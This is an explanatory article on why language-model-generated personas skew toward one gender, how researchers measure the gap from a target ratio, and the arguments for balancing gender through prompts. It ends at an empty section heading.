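# Gender balance in personas written by language models: why prompts impose it and whether it works

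## How a generated persona gets a gender

A persona is a short description of an invented person, including their name, age, gender, job, habits and goals. Designers wrote personas by hand before language models existed, using them to represent the people who would use a product. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 articles in which generative AI did some or all of this work, mostly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models write personas in seconds, but they tend to favour one gender when the prompt leaves gender open, so many people now ask for gender balance in their prompts. Knowing when a character becomes a woman or a man helps explain why such an instruction might work or fail.

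Personas have uses beyond product design. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested models on user personas and on children's bedtime stories. They were concerned that a lopsided set of personas can affect whose needs a design team considers, and that a lopsided set of stories can affect which jobs a child thinks of as possible. Researchers also question personas in place of survey respondents or an audience. Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, collected prompts from 27 articles, seven of which used personas to make predictions in this way. Developers also generate personas in bulk as synthetic data. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a collection of a million such records for Korea.

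### One token at a time

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. No separate step sets the character's gender.

Suppose a persona begins with the field "Name:", and the model gives Sarah a probability of 0.5, Maya 0.3, David 0.15 and Alex 0.05. If Alex is a woman half the time, the persona has a 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.025 = 0.825 probability of being a woman. Once the model has written "Sarah", it gives "she" nearly all the probability for each later pronoun.

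Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that can change the outcome of a response. At each position in responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, they substituted other tokens that the model had rated likely and had it generate many continuations. In many responses, changing one token was enough to change the outcome. In their example, a question about the British head of state, a response that first gives the current year as 2021 goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, while one that gives it as 2024 names King Charles. They did not test gender, but a first name plays much the same role in a persona as the year does in that example. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, likewise treat a name as one decision that carries through a whole story.

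They also found that models draw from few names. With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average. When a model reuses the same names, it also repeats the genders that go with them.

The format of the persona matters for the same reason. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had four models produce more than 1.5 million workers, each with seven fields listed in the order name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Because the name comes first, it has usually determined the gender before the model reaches that field. Many prompts never ask for a gender. Salminen and colleagues found age 16 times among the attributes in their prompts, name 12 times and gender 11 times. When a prompt doesn't ask for a gender, the character still usually gets one from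 the name or the first pronoun.

A persona's gender is sometimes decided before the model starts writing the persona. German nouns have a grammatical gender even when they leave a person's sex open, and in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), three models, including GPT-4o, gave the persona a gender matching the prompt's grammatical gender around 80% of the time. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can decide the mix of genders in that reasoning. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o4-mini for 24 stories about people in art and design without requesting balance, and the model's reasoning text already contained a plan for a mix of male, female and non-binary characters.

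An early token does not always determine a persona's gender. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to begin each answer with a marker token for male or female. In short answers, the gender matched the marker almost exactly. In stories about a day in someone's working life, the same method did no better on gender than the alternatives. A first name is probably more reliable than an abstract marker, since ordinary text so often pairs names with pronouns, but the result is a reason not to assume that either one settles the gender.

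Over many runs, the share of women settles near the probability that the model gives to a woman, which is 0.825 in the example above. The temperature setting can change this share. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and at zero the software always picks it, so a name with a probability of 51% appears every time, even if the only alternative has 49%.

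The probabilities come from two phases of training. A base model, such as the original GPT-3, has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using examples and human or automated feedback. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, could study every stage in OLMo 3 because its developer published the model after each one. The developer trained the base model on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally on tasks that a program can check. Because the base model had not been trained to follow instructions, Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a narrative to complete, whereas they told the later versions to write a narrative.

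They ran every version in two settings, one where the prompt stated the person's gender and one where it gave only occupation and education and the model had to supply the rest. A model's default gender is the one it gives a character when the prompt does not specify one. In OLMo 3, the default shifted at every stage of post-training, so a finding about GPT-3 can't be assumed to hold for a current assistant.

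### Counting characters and describing them

A set of personas can be balanced in representation, meaning how many of the characters are women, men or non-binary people, but badly unbalanced in portrayal, meaning how the model describes characters of each gender (their traits, roles, looks and power). For example, a model asked for ten engineers might make five of them women, but give the men patents, deadlines and teams to run while describing all five women by their looks. An instruction about numbers addresses only representation, and may or may not improve portrayal.

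Portrayal and representation require different measurements. To study portrayal, Gadhia and colleagues stated the gender and compared texts about women and men who were otherwise alike. To study representation, they left the gender out and counted how often each gender appeared. Dimgba and colleagues counted genders in their stories and separately extracted the words describing each main character.

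Counting the genders of generated personas takes some care. Lum and colleagues counted pronouns, assigned each text to the gender with more of them, and dropped texts that had none. That would have failed for Gadhia and colleagues, because 15.9% of their narratives with a stated gender were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, so they used a second language model as a classifier. Its label matched the stated gender in 90.5% of cases and was the other gender in 5.5%. In the remaining 4.0%, it found no gender. Differences of one or two percentage points between models may therefore come from the counting method.

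### Ways of asking for balance

A balance constraint is any requirement that the generated characters meet a stated gender ratio. Much depends on whether the model writes the characters together or separately. In a batch request, the model writes many characters in one response to a single prompt, and each finished character becomes part of the text it uses to generate the next. In separate requests, each call to the model produces one character without access to the others.

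Prompts commonly ask for either one persona or several at once. Salminen and colleagues found 17 sets of prompts that specified how many personas to write, of which 12 asked for one and others asked for 15, 20 or 30. Van der Linden and colleagues requested each persona separately to stop models from balancing one against another. Dimgba and colleagues chose batches of 24, which made the stories less detailed. Stories requested one at a time often ran past 800 words, while those in a batch shrank to between one and three sentences.

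A model's earlier answers affect its later ones. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), where the task was to answer "1" with a given probability, a model's second answer within a response tended to compensate for its first. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), most of the models that had access to their earlier choices came close to an even split by switching back and forth far more often than a coin would. This regularity is useful for a set of personas because chance alone often misses a quota. If a model wrote 24 personas in separate requests, each with an exactly even chance of being a woman, it would produce 12 women and 12 men only 16% of the time.

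The constraint can take six forms.

| Form | Example | What settles each character's gender |
|---|---|---|
| State each character's gender | "Write a persona of a female engineer" | The prompt |
| Set a quota in a batch request | "Write 24 personas, 12 women and 12 men" | The model, with the earlier characters in its text |
| State a ratio in separate requests | "Half of the personas should be women", sent 24 times | The model, with no other character in its text |
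| Call for diversity in general | "Make the characters diverse" | The model, with no number to meet |
| Let a program assign gender | Code draws a gender and inserts it into each prompt | The program |
| Retrain the model | Further training on texts in the desired ratio | The model's altered probabilities |

Stating each persona's gender in the prompt leaves the model little to get wrong, but the user has to keep count or have a program do it. Retraining is the only one of the six methods that changes the model itself.

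When each request produces only one persona, an instruction to follow a gender ratio makes sense only if the model treats the ratio as a probability. If the prompt asks for half women, each persona should have a one-half chance of being a woman, regardless of the others. Jiang and colleagues tested prompts of this type, and vaguer ones that told the model to follow real-world statistics without giving any.

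It can be hard to tell a quota from a general call for balance. Dimgba and colleagues asked for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders". This names no figure, but in a batch of 24 it can hardly mean anything except 12 women and 12 men. They had considered "fair" and "unbiased" but dropped both. When they asked GPT-4 what "unbiased" meant, it gave different answers at different times, including "demographically representative" and "religiously diverse". A set of personas that mirrors the workforce is demographically representative but may be far from half women.

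The term "constrained generation" could describe everything in the table. In work on personas, the constraint is usually a sentence in the prompt, which shifts the model's probabilities but guarantees nothing. Constrained decoding acts later, after the model has computed the probabilities for the next token and before one is drawn. Software sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and redistributes it among the remaining tokens, so the forbidden ones cannot appear.

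This guarantees that each persona has a permitted gender, but not that a set of personas is balanced. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "female", 0.1 to "male" and 0.1 to everything else in the gender field. A filter that permits only the first two makes every entry valid but raises the share of women to 0.89. To reach one half, something outside the filter would have to keep count and decide which personas' gender to force. Mozo Quesada and colleagues note the same limit for names, since decoding methods cannot detect when a name repeats across stories. These methods also need access to the model's token probabilities, which most users lack.

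### The gap from target

The target ratio is the set of gender shares that the characters are meant to match, for example half and half, or the shares in a real workforce. The gap from target is the absolute difference between the share of women that the model generated, *f*, and the target share, *t*:

gap = |*f* − *t*|

If 80% of the personas are women and the target is 50%, the gap is 0.30. The gap is also 0.30 if 20% are women, so its direction needs to be stated separately.

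Published studies use other names for what often comes to the same number. Dimgba and colleagues use total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences for all categories and halves the sum. Jiang and colleagues use mean absolute error, which adds up the same differences and divides by the number of categories. With two genders, the share of men is 1 − *f* and its target is 1 − *t*, so the men's difference is |(1 − *f*) − (1 − *t*)|, which equals |*f* − *t*|. Both measures then become

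½ × (|*f* − *t*| + |*f* − *t*|) = |*f* − *t*|

In the example, that is half of 0.30 + 0.30, or 0.30 again. The "neutrality" score of Lum and colleagues is instead the absolute difference between the shares of men and women in each occupation, here 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. This is always twice the gap from an even target, so their figures need halving before they can be compared with the rest.

Total variation distance, mean absolute error and the gap in the share of women are equal when there are only two gender categories, but they differ when there is a third. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), where models invented people from answers to a personality test, about 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary. If a set has 40% women, 30% men and 30% non-binary people, and the target is half women and half men, the shares differ from the target by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The total variation distance is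 then 0.30, the mean absolute error is 0.20, and the gap in the share of women is only 0.10.

Pooling occupations can hide a gap. If a set has equal numbers of nurses and mechanics, and every nurse is a woman and every mechanic is a man, the pooled gap from an even target is zero, but the gap within each occupation is 0.50. Jiang and colleagues and Lum and colleagues avoid this by scoring each occupation separately and then averaging the scores.

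Small samples produce the opposite problem, a gap when both genders are equally likely. Each gender's share would still differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.08 over 24 separate requests, and by 0.04 over 100.

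## What GPT-3 and later models do when gender is left open

When a prompt left gender open, GPT-3 invented more men than women. Most of the assistants researchers have tested since invent more women than men when they write about people at work. They are hardly more balanced, because they tend to give nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender, and several of them still invent more men than women in some other kinds of writing.

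### GPT-3 favoured men

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and briefly tested how it associates gender with occupation. They gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared how likely the next word was to indicate a man ("man", "male") or a woman ("woman", "female"). The male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. Jobs that require a lot of education, such as legislator and banker, leaned heavily towards men, as did manual jobs such as mason and millwright. Midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper leaned towards women.

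To measure the strength of the lean, they took the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each occupation and averaged it over all *n* occupations:

average bias = (1/*n*) × Σ log(P(female words) / P(male words))

A score of zero means no lean on average, and a negative score means a lean towards men. GPT-3 scored −1.11, so if the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones. Adding "competent" before the occupation lowered the score to −2.14, which on the same assumption makes male words more than eight times as likely. Adding "incompetent" left the score almost unchanged at −1.15, so simply adding an adjective doesn't explain the drop.

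*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports the same lean in another base model, which has three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Its score was −0.77, or about two to one in favour of men.

Brown and colleagues also sampled 800 continuations of each of several openings, such as "He was very" and "She was very", and counted the descriptive words. "Beautiful" appeared 158 times with female pronouns, compared with an average of about 24 for all the words they counted. The words most skewed towards men were more mixed and included "large", "lazy", "fantastic" and "jolly".

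These tests cover single words and short fragments, but Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, had GPT-3 write whole stories. They took prompts from 402 contemporary English-language fiction books, choosing sentences that named a main character but contained no "he" or "she". They found ten such sentences for each of 2,154 characters, and GPT-3 continued each sentence five times, producing more than 100,000 stories. For comparison, they used the passages that follow the same sentences in the books.

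They first inferred each character's gender from pronouns, counting a character as feminine or masculine if at least 75% of the character's pronouns were. Almost half of the 734,560 characters had no pronouns. For these they looked for a title such as "Mrs", and failing that they checked whether at least 90% of Americans born with the name since 1990 were of one gender. The name check is the weakest step, since American birth records are a poor guide to names from elsewhere.

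GPT-3's stories contained more masculine than feminine characters on average, and this was also true among only the characters with pronouns. The gap was only slightly smaller when the main character was a woman. The book passages also contained more masculine characters, so GPT-3 was repeating an imbalance that already exists in published fiction.

### How GPT-3 described women and men

Lucy and Bamman also scored the main characters on appearance, intellect and power. They turned the adjectives and verbs attached to each character into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. The appearance score is the average similarity between a character's words and 201 words about beauty and sex. The intellect score is calculated the same way with 98 words.

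Power needed a different method, because opposites such as "strong" and "weak" occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of 113 words for strength and dominance, subtracted the average for 141 words such as "afraid" and "submissive", and measured how closely each word *x* points in the resulting direction:

power(*x*) = cos(*x*, average of strong words − average of weak words)

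A positive score places a word towards the strong end. In both the stories and the books, feminine characters scored higher on appearance and masculine characters scored higher on power. Feminine characters scored highest on intellect, contrary to the usual stereotype.

Such differences could come from the prompts, since novelists put women and men in different situations. To rule this out, Lucy and Bamman used cases where GPT-3 had given the same character different genders in different continuations. For example, one prompt, from a book by Mahasweta Devi, says that a character called Douloti understood some things and not others. Douloti is "he" in one continuation and "she" in another. The researchers randomly paired stories from the same prompt, one of each gender, and repeated the analysis on 7,334 paired stories.

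The difference in intellect disappeared, but the differences in appearance and power remained. Feminine characters still appeared more in stories about family, and masculine ones more in stories about politics and war. The gap for family topics was half as large as in the full set, so the prompts had accounted for part of it. The gap for appearance topics barely shrank. Since the prompts were identical, the remaining differences must have arisen along with the gender GPT-3 chose.

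They also tried to change the portrayal through the prompt. Characters scored higher on intellect when the prompt had them do something intellectual, such as interpreting or critiquing. Prompts with powerful verbs did not produce more powerful characters. Women and other non-masculine characters whose prompts used such verbs still scored lower on power than the average for all masculine characters.

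### The reversal

By the time of ChatGPT, the imbalance had reversed, with women outnumbering men. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (2024), Spillner had GPT-3.5 write about a day in the life of people in 66 professions, half of them associated with women and half with men. A model that either followed those associations or had no gender preference would have produced roughly equal numbers of women and men overall. In a sample with 27 stories per profession, GPT-3.5's main characters were 1,171 women and 609 men.

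Most of the professions associated with women had no male characters. The professions associated with men varied. Butchers, carpenters and computer programmers were men even more often than people expect. Chefs, bankers and pilots were close to evenly split. At most 20% of the doctors, dentists, lawyers, astronauts and research scientists were men.

*LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) found a similar divide between professional and manual work in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 1% of its software engineers and 6% of its chief executives men, although men hold 80% and 69% of those jobs in the United States. It still made at least 95% of its butchers, firefighters and construction workers men. The lean toward women in senior jobs persisted in a 2026 test, where six models made 77% to 100% of US chief executives women.

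Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of stories in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. They asked ten models to write the opening and setting of a story and to give the full name of a main character in a given occupation. They sent each model the prompt 75 times for each of 106 occupations, in a new conversation every time, which produced 7,950 stories per model. They inferred gender from the names with software that matched their own labels in 98.77% of 3,000 stories.

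All ten models favoured women, who were typically the main characters in 65% to more than 80% of a model's stories. At least 80% of characters were women in 35 of the 106 occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. The 35 seem to be only the occupations where all ten models reached 80%, because each model alone had fewer than 20% men in its median occupation. In US labour statistics, the median occupation on the list is 47% male.

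Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most female to most male for each model and compared each ranking with two others. One came from labour statistics and the other from a 2003 study in which people rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of occupations that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

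All ten models matched the ratings better than they matched the labour statistics. The difference was clear for Gemma 2 27B (0.72 against 0.62) but small for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54). Both rankings fit fairly well, so it is safer to conclude that the models preserved the familiar order of occupations than that they followed stereotypes instead of the workforce.

A general shift towards women is compatible with that order, as these invented figures show.

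| Occupation | Share of women that people expect | Share of women in a model's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 85% | 100% |
| Accountant | 50% | 90% |
| Lawyer | 35% | 75% |
| Carpenter | 10% | 30% |

The share of women rises in every row, and the average goes from 45% to about 74%. The order of the occupations stays the same, so Kendall's tau between the two columns is 1. This model favours women overall and also stereotypes occupations such as nurse and carpenter. Only counting the characters would miss the stereotyping, and only comparing occupations would miss the overall shift towards women.

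### Nearly one gender per occupation

A model could produce 80% women by mixing genders within each occupation, or by writing only women for most occupations and only men for the rest. Van der Linden and colleagues collected enough personas for each of 41 occupations to distinguish these patterns. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium wrote the personas with no instruction about gender balance.

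One measure of imbalance is the share of an occupation's personas that have the more common gender. The median share across occupations was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, so in a typical occupation every persona had the same gender. The median was 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini, but one gender still made up over 90% of Gemini's personas in 20 of the 41 occupations.

They also calculated the entropy of each occupation, a measure of how mixed it is. If *p* is the share of women, then

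*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.72 for a split of 80 to 20, 0.08 for 99 to 1, and 0 when everyone has the same gender. It doesn't depend on which gender is in the majority.

| Source | Average entropy | Split with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 0.66 | about 83 to 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.45 | about 91 to 9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.30 | about 95 to 5 |
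| Mistral-medium | 0.15 | about 98 to 2 |

Real occupations are already far from gender-balanced, and the personas these models write are much more uniform. A designer who requests fifty nurses, one at a time, should expect nearly all of them to have the same gender, and requesting more wouldn't correct the imbalance.

The models usually gave an occupation the same majority gender it has in the workforce. They reversed the majority in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation (16%), across four models and 41 occupations. Of those reversals, 20 turned an occupation with mostly male workers into one with mostly female personas, and seven did the opposite. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but between 59% and 100% of each model's chef personas. Gemini had the most reversals, including engineers (15% women in the workforce, 78% in its personas) and software developers (20% in the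 workforce, 85% in its personas). The occupations where the models overrepresented men most included truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

It is less clear whether the models favour women overall. Van der Linden and colleagues used a regression to estimate the shift in a median occupation, where about 36% of real workers are women. A positive shift means the model generates a higher share of women than the workforce has. Their main estimates give less weight to occupations that would otherwise strongly influence the result. The last column below shows the shift calculated in the same way from the unweighted coefficients in their appendix.

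| Model | Reported shift (percentage points) | Shift without the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | +11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 | +10 |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 | +10 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 | +1 |
| All four pooled | −6.1 | not reported |

The pooled estimate has the opposite sign from the estimates for three of the four models it combines. Van der Linden and colleagues report both sets of figures without reconciling them, and elsewhere describe women as modestly overrepresented on average. Removing the weighting changes the sign of Gemini's shift. The unweighted estimates are imprecise, with 95% margins of roughly 11 to 17 points in either direction. The regression therefore can't show which way the models lean in a typical occupation. The findings of near-uniform genders and lopsided reversals are much firmer because they come from direct counts.

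The personas' salaries were a rare case where gender made little difference. In the occupations compared, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women, but the median gap between male and female personas was zero for three of the four models. This comparison covers at most 24 occupations per model, because many occupations had personas of only one gender.

Newer models don't seem to link gender and occupation any less than older ones do. For *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) collected 10,000 personas from each of 12 models by asking for 20 "diverse" user profiles at a time. They measured how closely gender and occupation were associated with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0, when every occupation has the same mix of genders, to 1, when the two are as closely tied as possible. They then rescaled it so that a score above 1 counts as very high.

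GPT-4 scored 0.80, GPT-4o 0.94 and GPT-5 1.07. GPT-5 nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, had the lowest score of the 12 at 0.78, so the association did not grow in every new model. These scores don't measure the total numbers of women and men. The association appeared even though the word "diverse" in the prompt mildly requested variety.

### Personality tests and talking animals

The lean towards women is much less consistent when a prompt doesn't start from an occupation. In *The Personality Trap*, five models received 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and invented a person to fit each set, with a gender and an occupation. GPT-3.5 made 91% of these people women, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88%. Llama 3.1 70B made 78% of its people men, and Llama 3.2 3B made every one a man. GPT-4o made 45% men and 26% women, and most of the others were non-binary.

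These differences can't come from the answers, which were the same for every model. GPT-4o had written the answers while playing students from a group that was 79% female. A model could not be expected to recover that figure from a personality test, but the range from 0% to 91% shows how little the questionnaire constrained the choice of gender.

A persona prompt can influence gender through details that don't mention it. When the researchers changed the answers to give every persona the maximum score for neuroticism, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of women rose from 88% to 98%. When they did the same for psychoticism, a trait linked to aggression and antisocial behaviour, 97% of Claude's personas and 89% of GPT-4o's became non-binary. The researchers knew of no evidence linking psychoticism to non-binary identity in real people, and warned that the association could present non-binary identity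 as a disorder.

When language models write stories about animals, they make the animal masculine far more often than feminine. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a sentence in which a talking animal announces that it must go somewhere. Using seven animals and four destinations, they collected 23,800 short stories. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of them and feminine in 2.2%. In the rest, the model used "it" or "they", or repeated the name of the animal.

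The models differed mainly in how often they avoided gender. OLMo 3 did so in 85% of its stories and GPT-5.1 in 33%. Fewer than 4% of characters were feminine in each of the six models. GPT-5.1 had the highest share of masculine characters at 65%, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4o.

Finkley and colleagues compared these results with 1,327 stories by readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, who had completed almost the same sentence. The readers made 39.8% of the animals masculine and 13.4% feminine, and Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely to make an animal feminine. However, the readers' sentence always sent the animal to a river, so the closer comparison is with the models' river stories, where 31.6% of animals were masculine and 2.8% feminine. In those stories, the models made animals feminine about four fifths less often than the readers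 did, and masculine about a fifth less often.

### How well standard bias tests predict the default

Since the default depends so much on the task, a general bias test may be a poor guide to what a model will do with a persona prompt. Lum and colleagues checked this with three Llama 2 models and four Flan-PaLM models. Their standard tests included next-word probabilities after an occupation, much like the GPT-3 test, and questions about whom a pronoun refers to. They compared the results with bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for people learning English.

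They scored every task on how far the model was from an even split, which gender it favoured, and how closely it followed stereotypes. Of the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on the standard version of all three measures. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and task, while a model picked at random would be expected to be the least biased in about three. Results on one realistic task didn't predict results on another well either, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories won't necessarily write balanced personas.

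Seven models from two families is a small sample, and all of them are now old, but the result fits the later evidence. Llama 3.2 3B favoured women in the occupation stories of Chen and colleagues but invented only men from personality tests. The original GPT-3 paper contains a similar mismatch. GPT-3 strongly preferred male words when predicting the next word, but when a pronoun referred to the person with the occupation, it identified that person correctly more often for "she" (81.7%) than for "he" (76.7%).

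Anyone who wants to know a model's default for a particular persona prompt therefore has to run that prompt many times and count how often each gender appears. They also have to repeat the count when the model changes, because the default can change too, as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in the animal stories.

### Did post-training cause the shift?

Chen and colleagues suggest that models began to favour women because of post-training. When they gave their story task to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model without post-training, 82% of the main characters were men. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which had extensive post-training, produced mostly women.

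This comparison can't isolate the cause, because GPT-2 XL is also far smaller than GPT-4o, was trained on older text and was never trained to follow instructions.

Other results make size an unlikely explanation. GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, both leaned towards men without post-training. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B are far smaller, but both favoured women in the occupation stories. The evidence on Megatron-Turing comes from a next-word test, which may not predict which gender a model favours in stories, but GPT-3 favoured men in its stories too. Changes in training text are harder to rule out, because they happened over the same years as changes in post-training.

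The best evidence on how post-training affects a model's default is still the stage-by-stage comparison of OLMo 3 by Gadhia and colleagues. The first shift they found could partly reflect the different prompt that the base model needed, but the shifts between later stages could not. Post-training can clearly change a model's default, so it is a plausible cause of the defaults in the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested, although nobody has run the same comparison on most of them.

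If post-training is the cause, it did not give models a general preference for women. GPT-4o favoured women in occupation stories, but it invented more men than women from personality tests, and its animals were masculine 14 times as often as feminine. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have worked on stories about doctors and flight attendants but not on stories about bears. Their results fit that expectation, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the models copy human animal stories, which favour masculine characters too. Finkley and colleagues also say that differences in training data or design could play a part.

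It is also unclear whether developers intended the shift. They may have deliberately trained models to write about more women in professional jobs, or the people who rated answers may just have preferred such stories. Van der Linden and colleagues connect Gemini's many reversals to Google's efforts to increase diversity, but the Google statement they cite is about its image generator, which makes it weak evidence about text. They also argue that post-training changes the strength of a bias more easily than its structure. The occupation stories fit this argument, because the share of women rose almost everywhere while nurses and carpenters stayed at opposite ends of the ranking.

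## The case for balancing gender by instruction, and three rival views

A designer who doesn't want the model's default gender mix can use the prompt to ask for equal numbers of women and men. Some researchers would rather match a real population, which may be far from half women. Others think the number of women matters less than how the model describes them. Some designers would leave gender out of personas unless the task needs it.

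### Equal numbers

In *Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models*, Salminen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 450 personas of people with addictions. They worried that a set of personas could be "overwhelmingly male or predominantly young", and that the people using it would then overlook everyone else. For example, a team that plans an app for gambling addiction around ten male personas might never consider what women who gamble need.

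They also balanced the set to control for gender, which makes women and men easier to compare. If both groups vary about equally, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is proportional to

√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. For a fixed total, this is smallest when the groups are equal. With 405 women and 45 men, the uncertainty would be two thirds larger than with 225 of each.

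Another reason to balance gender is visibility in professional roles. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) points out that film and television have shown men in a much wider range of jobs than women, and cites a study which found that sites such as Twitter, Wikipedia and Shutterstock disproportionately present librarians and nurses as women. If generated personas add to these images, a balanced set has some value even when no design decision depends on it. Dimgba and colleagues likewise chose equal shares as the goal for their stories.

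The practical argument for using an instruction is that it takes almost no effort. Anyone can add a sentence to a prompt, without training data or access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A designer can't retrain a closed model without the developer's help, and Amin and colleagues found that 70 of the 81 articles they reviewed used OpenAI's GPT models, most of which are closed.

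Most people who generate personas already specify demographics. Salminen and colleagues collected prompts from 27 articles, 21 of which requested at least one demographic detail, and such details made up 52% of the information requested. A request for balance fits easily into prompts like these. However, Salminen and colleagues criticise the common habit of requesting a single persona, which can't represent the full range of users and leaves nothing to balance.

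The 450 addiction personas provide some early evidence that instructions work. Salminen, Liu and colleagues stated the gender in the prompts for 300 of them, and GPT-4 followed the instruction every time. They left gender open for the other 150, and GPT-4 produced exactly 75 women and 75 men. If each persona had independently had a 50% chance of being a woman, an even split would have occurred only about 6.5% of the time.

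The likely explanation is the way they requested the personas. Sending GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly had produced nearly identical people, so they asked for a list of 30 brief personas and then had the model expand each one. With a single list, GPT-4 could balance each new persona against the earlier ones. Its personas were far less balanced when van der Linden and colleagues requested them one at a time. The two studies also differ in subject (one specified an addiction, the other an occupation), so the list may not explain the whole difference. Still, a designer who requests a long list may get gender balance without asking for it.

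### A real population

Personas began as summaries of research on real users, so their make-up is a factual claim about those users. If a fifth of the people who use a product are women, a set that is half women misdescribes them. Amin and colleagues advise developers to check generated personas against demographic statistics or real user data, because language models' personas deviate systematically from real populations. In one article they reviewed, 72% of the generated technology professionals had attended elite universities, compared with 9% in LinkedIn data. Each of those personas might look believable alone, so developers can find the error only by comparing the set with real people.

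User data may also reduce stereotyping. *Is stereotyping inevitable when designing with personas?* (Turner and Turner, 2010) cites earlier work that found more stereotyping in personas designers wrote from intuition than in those they wrote from data. A model that invents users without data is in much the same position as a designer who relies on intuition. In the review by Amin and colleagues, about half of the articles used only real user data, while 32% used only synthetic data.

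The argument for matching is strongest when personas replace the people in a study. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, give models life stories so that their answers can approximate those of human subjects. *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors* (2024) uses personas in place of crowd workers who had judged whether texts were toxic. The original study had 641 participants, 54% of them women. Earlier research had found that such judgements depend on the rater's identity, beliefs and experiences, so a panel with a different mix of people could produce a different average.

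The size of that error is easy to calculate. Let *t* be the share of women in the real population and *f* their share among the personas. Suppose the personas answer just as real people would, with an average of *a* for women and *b* for men. The true average is *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*, and the personas' average is *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*. Subtracting one from the other gives

error = (*f* − *t*) × (*a* − *b*)

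The error is therefore the panel's gap from the target share of women, multiplied by the difference between women's and men's answers. Suppose women call a text toxic 20 percentage points more often than men, and 54% of the real raters are women. A panel of only women would overstate the toxicity rate by 0.46 × 20 = 9.2 points, while an evenly split panel would understate it by 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points. If women and men gave the same answers, the panel's gender mix would not affect the result.

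Researchers can also correct the mix afterwards, as survey statisticians do, by giving more weight to answers from people the sample underrepresents. With 90 women and ten men, and a target of one half, each man's answer would count nine times as much as each woman's. The result would no longer lean towards the women's answers, but it would be imprecise because half of it would depend on ten personas. With 100 women and no men, there are no men's answers to reweight, which is a serious problem with models that give everyone in an occupation the same gender.

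Equal numbers can be useful even to someone who wants to match a population that isn't evenly split. A researcher could generate as many women as men, to get enough answers from both, and then weight the answers to the population's real shares. A designer who only reads through the personas can't weight them, and so has to choose between equal numbers and the real shares.

Getting the gender ratio right doesn't guarantee that personas of women answer as women would. Moon and colleagues note that earlier attempts to get models to match individual people had only limited success. There is also a philosophical argument over whether a set of personas should reflect the world as it is, but someone who wants to predict what real users will do has little reason to prefer any other target.

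### What the numbers leave out

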